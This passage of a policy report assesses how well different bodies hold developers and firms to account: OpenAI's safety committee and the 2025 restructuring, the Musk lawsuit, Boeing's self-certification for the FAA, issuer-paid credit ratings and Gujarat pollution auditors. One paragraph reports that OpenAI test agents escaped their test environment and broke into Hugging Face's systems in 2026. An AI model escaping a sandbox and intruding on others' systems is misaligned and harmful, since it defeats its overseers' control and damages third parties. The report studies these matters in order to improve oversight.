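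Under the 2025 conditions, the committee can still require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's role covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not just existential dangers. That would include a chatbot that damages its users' mental health.

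On paper this is a much stronger power than that of Anthropic's trustees, who can act only through the directors they elect.

The committee is less separate from the company than this suggests. For most of the first year, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so using the Foundation's power to dismiss company directors would mostly have meant its directors removing themselves. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The conditions require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may achieve little, since warning people about self-serving bias did not eliminate it in the bargaining experiments.

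The conditions also required OpenAI to have a second director who served only the Foundation within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, as a director. He joined the committee and will be a nonvoting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's condition and probably California's, although California's text requires a "current" director and Christiano was not one when the state signed it.

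Christiano has the technical knowledge that most directors lack, and he had reservations about OpenAI when he joined its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible way to judge a committee that meets in private. Christiano remains an adviser to the US government's AI testing centre, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any evaluation of a model.

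### Objections to the deal

Opponents mainly complained that a charity had let investors take a larger share of something it held for the public. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried once, when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, which somewhat supports Weissman's argument. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) was less dismissive. It judged the deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal, chiefly because directors must put the mission first on safety.

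Before the final deal, OpenAI (2025) answered its critics in a May 2025 letter to Bonta, maintaining that it was meeting all its legal obligations and that many of the opponents' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Altman later told the jury in Musk's case that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. That may well be true, but needing investors' money does not show that the charity can resist the investors. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

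### Whether the committee has used its power

The best evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

Kolter's testimony about the delays is better evidence than any that Anthropic's trustees have given the public, and it counts against Weissman's view that the control is illusory. But the testimony, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, does not identify the models or the dates, so it does not show that the committee used its power in 2026. It also does not show how much the delays cost, and a company's owners would probably want it to accept an inexpensive delay anyway.

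In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next flagship model, and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the company, acting under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it wrote for deciding when a model is safe to release. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, the committee has the final say on releases. Astra came out in early September, so the committee had presumably approved it or chosen not to intervene, but it has not explained which it did or why.

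The framework gave the committee little guidance on Astra. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it classified Astra as critical before doing so and was still working out the safeguards. The committee's power to halt a release even if the thresholds permit it is most useful in such a case, because nobody has yet written the applicable rule.

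A power to halt releases could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the platform's systems. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later.

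The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have questioned these decisions if someone had told it about them. The public does not know whether anyone did. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's security incidents by the time Christiano was appointed.

It is also unclear who does the committee's work between meetings. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If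 the committee is short of staff, the Foundation can therefore get them from the company. But they would still be the company's employees, so the committee might do better to hire its own.

In September 2026, the coalition reviewed twenty of OpenAI's commitments. It rated the company compliant with five and partly compliant with one. It found potential breaches of three, including the commitment to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and rated three as undecided or uncertain. It presumed that OpenAI was complying with the remaining eight, mostly because it had no public evidence either way. The coalition had fought the restructuring and had strong reason to look for violations, so its failure to confirm any is somewhat reassuring. But even a well-informed critic had to guess about eight of the twenty commitments, and most people know far less. The company's first annual public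 report on its mission, due around the end of October, was the obvious place to provide the missing information.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

At Anthropic, only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance their duties. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so American law mostly relies on the state attorney general to enforce its directors' duties. In Delaware, Attorney General Jennings represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, which her office describes as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. Members of the public generally cannot sue, and donors can only in limited circumstances.

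Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, a significant reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal and bill the Foundation. Because the Foundation does not choose the experts, this avoids the main weakness of having the party under review pay for the review. The company's senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

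These notice rules protect OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI need not notify the state before it launches a dangerous model unless the launch involves one of the listed changes. Notice also doesn't give the attorney general a veto. If the attorney general objects under the memorandum and OpenAI goes ahead, a San Francisco court has to settle the dispute. (California brought its own suit against OpenAI in 2026.) The attorneys general are experts in law, not AI, so they are better placed to notice that a committee has lost its powers than that it has approved the wrong model.

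States also have their own interests. The memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI for bringing California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay there. This gives Bonta, who is responsible for enforcing the charity's purpose, a reason to keep the business growing in his state, though it doesn't show that he went easy on the company.

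Musk tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose as a donor. He accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by turning it into a business. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

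At trial, the jury heard two opposite views of profit and safety. Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought to make a profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026), though his objection would apply to xAI as well. Altman said OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity" through hard work (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not intend to choose between them, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

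On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He sued in 2024, but any harm to him had occurred before the legal cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 for his three claims, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports.

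The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a technicality, and International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) notes that the timing meant the court did not have to fully examine the deeper claims. Such deadlines make it harder to police a charity's purpose. OpenAI moved towards commerce in stages over several years, and a donor who sues at the first stage may have little harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clear evidence.

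Musk said he would appeal the charity claims to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, International Business Times reported only his promise to appeal those claims. It also reported that xAI had a separate trade secrets appeal before the same court.

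## Boeing's employees as certifiers for the FAA

OpenAI's safety committee may have to use the company's own employees to check its models. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has long similarly relied on findings by manufacturers' own employees, a practice called delegated certification. At Boeing, this practice failed to stop a flaw in the 737 MAX that led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

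### How a Boeing engineer acts for the regulator

Congress first permitted this kind of delegation in the 1920s. Today, the FAA grants a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a unit inside the company to approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the agency. Boeing has had one since 2009. Its unit had more than 1,000 members when an expert panel examined it for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in 2024.

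Boeing's other engineers produce the evidence that a part meets the rules, and a unit member decides whether it does. While making that decision, the member represents the FAA and must by law act independently of Boeing, but Boeing is still the member's employer. The FAA writes the safety standards, chooses which findings to delegate and audits the unit. It also issues the type certificate, which approves the whole design.

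The usual justification is that the FAA could not do all this work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post in favour of delegation, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of Boeing's engineers do not certify anything, but the FAA would still need many more people to replace Boeing's 1,000-person certification unit.

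Unit members are therefore unusually well-informed judges. They can examine the design while it is still changing and refuse to approve a part that does not comply. But their pay and careers depend on the company seeking the approval.

### A new system presented as an old one

Boeing developed the MAX under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to it without simulator training. That training takes time and costs airlines money, so avoiding it made the aircraft easier to sell.

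The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this aim affected the design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the report's main findings rest on Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records.

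The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

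In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency about it.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed to move the stabiliser, the tail surface that controls pitch. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

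Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly correct a malfunction. Federal guidance allowed them four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report the test to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, and it did not return to service until November 2020.

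A second sensor input and some simulator training would almost certainly have cost Boeing less than the twenty-month grounding did, so the company's interest probably coincided with the public's in this case. Boeing still made the wrong decision because it underestimated the risk, and the people checking its estimate for the FAA did not correct it.

### Delegation or concealment?

After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel of technical experts to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, because the agency knew too little about the system and had only "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel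 also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, Insurance Journal (2019) reports. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as having in effect audited its own work.

But the FAA had not delegated every important decision. Its own officials allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the manual. They had no stake in selling the aircraft, but they did not know how powerful the system had become. An independent engineer with the same information might well have agreed to the request, so the main fault was Boeing's failure to tell the officials.

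The FAA made at least one other questionable decision that neither delegation nor concealment explains. It exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, because it accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

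Delegation did harm because the FAA depended on Boeing employees who did not report problems to it. Four of the employees authorised to act for the agency knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. In 2015 an authorised employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the employee did not report them to the FAA.

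Some of these employees broke no FAA rule by staying silent, so an engineer could meet every formal requirement and still leave the agency unaware of a serious danger. Self-serving bias may have made the worries seem less serious than they were, and some employees had reason to fear speaking up. Withheld information was probably the more direct cause of the failure, but delegation helps explain how several people working for the FAA could know about a danger without the agency finding out.

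### Evidence of pressure

Boeing surveyed its authorised employees in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures may be too high if unhappy employees were more likely to respond, or too low if frightened employees did not respond. Either way, Boeing had a clear warning two years before the first crash. Congress obtained the survey only because a whistleblower supplied it.

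The FAA's employees were also under pressure. In a draft survey of its safety staff in 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, 49 per cent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report problems. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one over lightning protection on the 787, and concluded that there was regulatory capture. If the FAA had taken back every finding on the MAX, its own staff would have faced some of the same pressure as Boeing's employees.

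The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, focused more on procedure. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that limits in the agency's guidance and certification processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the audit also found that Boeing's ODA was not structured to ensure that its members were independent enough of the company. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, but the auditors doubted that the agency's existing oversight could identify the next serious danger.

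### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers of airliners must now give the FAA details of any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical new design feature. If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to explain the redesign, and the FAA would have had good reason to ask about the ten-second test.

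Other provisions deal with the independence of ODA unit members. Companies still select the members, but the FAA must approve each new one, and supervisors who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties. These penalties would deter less if the FAA were unwilling to impose them. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the Democratic congressmen who had led the House investigation, complained in a letter to the inspector general that the agency was reluctant even to consider civil enforcement against Boeing over the MAX.

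The act also ordered the expert review that produced the 2024 report. The panel was not wholly independent. The FAA selected its members, including the manager of the agency's office for certifying Boeing's aircraft, and the members signed nondisclosure agreements with Boeing. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel nevertheless interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and reached critical conclusions.

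Boeing had by then separated the unit's management from the company's design engineers and business divisions. The panel thought this reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them, because Boeing could still use salaries and layoff rankings to punish members. Despite the formal change, some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors. Supervisors who controlled members' pay also took part in the annual audits of the members' work for the FAA. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms were working, Boeing supplied none.

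The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's own unit members, without consulting either. In those cases, Boeing's employees seem to have been stricter than the FAA's managers. The FAA later agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its statement *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

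### The case for keeping delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that, over a century, flying became very safe while manufacturers' employees made many of the findings. Even the inspector general began a critical audit by crediting the FAA with an excellent historical record. The two crashes, though terrible, are a small part of that record.

But the safety record does not show how much delegation contributed. Better engines, training and accident investigation also made flying safer, and Boeing earned most of its record under earlier arrangements, since its present unit dates only from 2009. Delegation has clearly been compatible with a high level of safety, which is a good reason not to abolish it after one failure but a weaker reason to keep every feature of the current system.

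Expertise is likewise a reason for Boeing's engineers to run the tests and interpret the results, but not for Boeing's managers to set those engineers' pay. The FAA could set the pay of unit members, or at least review every pay cut and unwanted transfer, without losing any of their knowledge. It would also need enough experts of its own to understand what the unit members told it. The panel found that experienced people were leaving both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit.

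An AI regulator could find delegation attractive for the same reasons, but it would first need written standards for the developer's employees to apply and the power to refuse a certificate, both of which the FAA already has.

### Boeing regains a power it had lost

After the crashes, the FAA did withdraw one of the powers it had delegated to Boeing, the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. Each aircraft needs a certificate before an airline receives it, confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA took over issuing the certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects.

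FAA officials tried to return the task in August 2023. The inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on just three inspections, according to View from the Wing. The attempt stalled after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

The second attempt was more careful. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall ODA for three years in May 2025, and that September the agency and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months. It returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. FAA inspectors continue to audit and monitor production.

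Alternating weeks was a reasonable test. Both groups checked aircraft from the same factories, so if Boeing's inspectors had been ignoring defects, they should have reported fewer than the FAA's. But Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the FAA was comparing results, and may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. The FAA could guard against this by continuing to inspect a random sample of finished aircraft itself.

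The test also covered only production. A 737 MAX built in 2018 exactly to the approved design would still have contained the flaw in MCAS. The July decision does not let Boeing approve new designs on its own, including those of the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

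## Bond ratings paid for by the issuer

Boeing's certifiers worked for the company whose aircraft they checked. A credit rating agency is separate from the businesses whose debts it judges, but they usually choose the agency and pay its fee. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Its seller, the issuer, wants a high rating because investors accept less interest on a bond they believe is safe. There is half a century of evidence about how this auditee-pays arrangement works.

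### Why the law made ratings matter

A credit rating is an opinion, given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. Grades run from AAA down to D, and a bond needs at least BBB- or its equivalent to count as "investment grade", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue about 95 per cent of the ratings in use.

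John Moody sold the first bond ratings to investors in a printed volume in 1909. No law required anyone to use them, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they changed bond yields, so investors evidently learned something from them.

Regulators later wrote ratings into their own rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American securities markets, began using them to decide how much capital a dealer must hold against its bonds. Only ratings from recognised agencies counted. The SEC recognised the big three at once and added just four more by 2000, without defining what an agency had to do to qualify. White (2010), in *Markets*, says that regulators outsourced their judgements about bonds to the agencies.

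In the same years, the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Nobody is sure why, but photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a ratings manual without paying for it, and issuers who needed a rating to sell to regulated institutions were willing to buy one.

### Shopping for a rating

An issuer that can choose its rater can inflate the published rating even if every rater is honest. Suppose a bond has a 2 per cent chance of default, and each rater is equally likely to estimate 1, 2 or 3 per cent, so each is right on average. The issuer asks several raters for a preliminary view, hires the one with the lowest estimate, and does not disclose the other estimates.

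| Raters consulted | Average published estimate | Chance that the published estimate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.56% | 56% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 70% |

If the issuer consults three raters, the chance that at least one gives an estimate of 1 per cent is 19 in 27. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many raters the issuer had consulted, but they see only the one it hired.

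The inflation grows with the disagreement among raters. If their estimates were 1.9, 2 and 2.1 per cent, consulting all three would lower the published average only to 1.93 per cent. Shopping should therefore do little damage with ordinary corporate bonds, which are fairly uniform and have a long record, and much more with new and complicated securities. Shopping also puts pressure on the raters, because one that keeps losing business by estimating 3 per cent has a reason to estimate 2 next time.

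An AI developer could mislead the public in the same way by consulting three safety assessors about the delay in the worked example and naming only the one who estimated 0.03 points.

### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Payment may also change a rater's own judgement, though this is harder to establish. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, which created a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A recession or a general change in standards would have affected both agencies, so it could not easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's.

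Ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues calculated that this cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but it doesn't show that S&P became less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies predicted defaults better and sooner after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies paid by investors. This suggests that S&P's higher ratings were better informed, which may well be because issuers tell more to a rater they have hired.

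Both findings could be true, since a rater might learn more from its clients and also become more lenient towards the valuable ones. The rise occurred only where S&P had more to gain, which favours the conflict-of-interest explanation. It doesn't settle the matter, because large issuers may both pay more and have more to disclose. The shift was also modest, at a fifth of a category on 1970s corporate bonds, and cannot by itself account for what happened to mortgage ratings thirty years later.

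### Mortgage securities before 2008

Banks create mortgage-backed securities by pooling home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. They can pool those securities again into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Yearly sales of private mortgage-backed securities reportedly grew from $126bn in 2000 to $1.145tn in 2006, and by early 2007 complex products of this kind brought in 53 per cent of Moody's revenue. The rating agencies gave many of these products AAA ratings, then downgraded many of them, often to below investment grade.

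A study summarised by the Review of Finance compared ratings across types of debt and found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured products, which include mortgage securities, as from rating corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds. The link between revenue and optimism held after the researchers allowed for each bond's size, coupon, maturity and date of issue. But revenue from mortgage products peaked during a housing boom, when many respected observers with no fees at stake also expected house prices to keep rising. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible causes of the bad ratings, including mortgage fraud, too few staff and models that left out periods of falling house prices.

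Stronger evidence that money affected decisions comes from facts S&P acknowledged in the Department of Justice's 2015 *Settlement Agreement*. In 2004 the head of S&P's CDO group wanted an updated rating model to improve the company's market share, and he resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would lose the company business. In July 2005 S&P slowed the release of the new model after an investment bank said S&P would miss business opportunities by using it.

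In February 2007, the S&P staff who monitored existing ratings recommended public warnings about securities from roughly 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included people who rated new deals approved warnings for only 11. Over the next few months, S&P continued to rate CDOs built largely from subprime mortgage securities, without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. In July it issued warnings on 612 classes of securities at once.

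### The puffery defence

Throughout this period S&P told the public that money did not influence its ratings. It said in its 2004 code of practice that the issuer's fee "must not be a factor" in the analysis or the rating, and in 2006 it called this principle a "central tenet".

The US government sued S&P and its parent company for fraud in February 2013, seeking as much as $5bn in penalties. According to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, S&P answered that reasonable investors would not have relied on the statements at issue because they were "puffery", the legal term for a boast too vague for anyone to take literally, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee. Cooley's *S&P loses the first round against the DOJ* reports that S&P applied the label even to its codes of conduct and official policies.

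Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the case that July. Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light* reports that he called the argument "deeply and unavoidably troubling". S&P had also argued that faulty ratings could not have fooled the banks selling the securities, because the banks had the same information and models as its analysts. According to Carrier Management, Carter asked whether, if that was true and nobody believed in S&P's objectivity, its ratings had "added absolutely zero material value as a predictor of creditworthiness".

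S&P settled before trial in 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375bn, half as a federal penalty and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The federal half was about a seventh of the $5bn. No court decided whether S&P had committed fraud, and other courts need not follow Carter's preliminary ruling.

The ruling nevertheless suggests that a company takes a legal risk when it advertises its objectivity and later says that nobody should have believed it. The risk is greatest for specific claims about how the company makes decisions. Courts had been more forgiving about the ratings themselves. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, cites a 2009 decision that treated ratings as opinions, for which an agency could be liable only if it did not genuinely believe them. A developer that sincerely underestimated a risk might have a similar defence. It would find it harder to defend a claim that its sales staff play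 no part in release decisions if its emails showed otherwise.

This may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, so a developer that specifies who takes part in a decision and what they may consider deserves more credit than one that says only that it puts safety first. Even a precise promise is weak evidence when a company first makes it. Investors in 2006 could read S&P's code of conduct but not its emails, which became public only after a lawsuit.

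### Reputation, and payment by investors

Defenders of the agencies have traditionally argued that they sell credibility and would be foolish to risk it for a fee. The economist White (2009) also pointed out to the Senate that the major agencies had charged issuers since the early 1970s, long before the serious problems appeared. Something must have restrained them in the meantime, plausibly concern for their reputation.

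It may have restrained them less in the mortgage market. An agency with thousands of corporate clients can afford to lose one, but an agency that rates mortgage deals for a small number of banks may not be able to. The SEC raised this possibility in its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011).

Partnoy (2017) raises a deeper objection in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* He argues that a rating works mainly as a "regulatory license", which issuers buy because the rules give it legal effect, whether or not it tells investors anything. If so, an agency's reputation matters much less to its sales. The same three agencies still dominate the market after the crisis, which supports his argument. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Most have reportedly done so, though Partnoy found reliance on ratings still pervasive,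 and in 2020 the Federal Reserve again required them for some of its emergency lending.

AI policy analysts have compared private AI auditors with rating agencies. If Partnoy's argument also applies to them, developers will prefer the most lenient auditor when a law requires a certificate but doesn't provide for checks on its quality.

Investors could pay instead, as they did before the 1970s and as the clients of three smaller American agencies still did in 2009. Coffee (2010), a law professor, thinks piecemeal reform cannot remove the conflicts and presents payment by subscribers as one of the basic choices. But investors have interests in the rating too. A fund that owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, while a fund about to buy would welcome a low rating because it lowers the price. Investors can also benefit from ratings that others paid for, which leaves agencies less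 money for research.

Having investors pay for ratings would be even harder to copy for AI. Investors lose money when a rating is too generous, so as a group they have reason to pay for accuracy, but nobody could collect a subscription from everyone a dangerous AI model might harm.

### A board to assign the raters

In May 2010 the Senate voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing which agency gave the first rating. An issuer would have had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, most of whose members would have represented investors. The board would have picked a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or a similar method, and could have given more work to agencies with better records. It could not have considered the issuer's preference. The issuer would still have paid the agency a reasonable fee.

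The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, told the SEC to study the idea and then set up such a system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". This wording let the SEC decide that no system was needed. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but did not go on to write the rule. The instruction is still in the U.S. Code, under *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*. In 2022 a House Financial Services Committee discussion draft, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, proposed to revive the board and extend it to corporate issuers.

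The staff's main objection was that issuers could still shop for ratings, because the Senate plan let them buy more after the assigned one. This objection is only partly right. In the example above, an issuer whose assigned rater estimated 3 per cent could still look for another who would estimate 1 per cent. But shopping would not change the average assigned estimate of 2 per cent, and the Senate's text would have required the issuer to tell the public which rating was assigned. Issuers would still benefit from shopping if investors, or the rules investors must follow, accepted the best rating available.

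Other objections are harder to answer. The staff worried that some agencies would not take part. The three largest already produced about 94 per cent of structured ratings, so a lottery might mostly have redistributed work among the same firms. Investors might also have trusted assigned ratings too much because the government had organised the system. The Senate's text required a disclaimer on each assigned rating, but that might not have been enough to prevent this.

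The board would also have needed a way to tell good raters from bad ones. Bonds default often enough to provide some evidence, though it can take years. A board that assigned assessors to AI developers would have almost no such evidence on the rarest and worst risks, so it would have to judge assessors by the quality of their work. In 2010, neither the Senate nor the SEC could point to a trial of random assignment, though economists were running one with factory auditors in Gujarat.

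## An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, many factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had to hire and pay private auditors to report their pollution to the state regulator. In 2009 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year trial in which about half the factories in their sample could no longer choose or pay their auditor. The trial directly tested whether auditors are biased by being chosen and paid by the companies they audit, while the history of bond ratings offers only suggestive evidence of such bias.

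### The old system

In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

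Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. This was despite apparently strict rules. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

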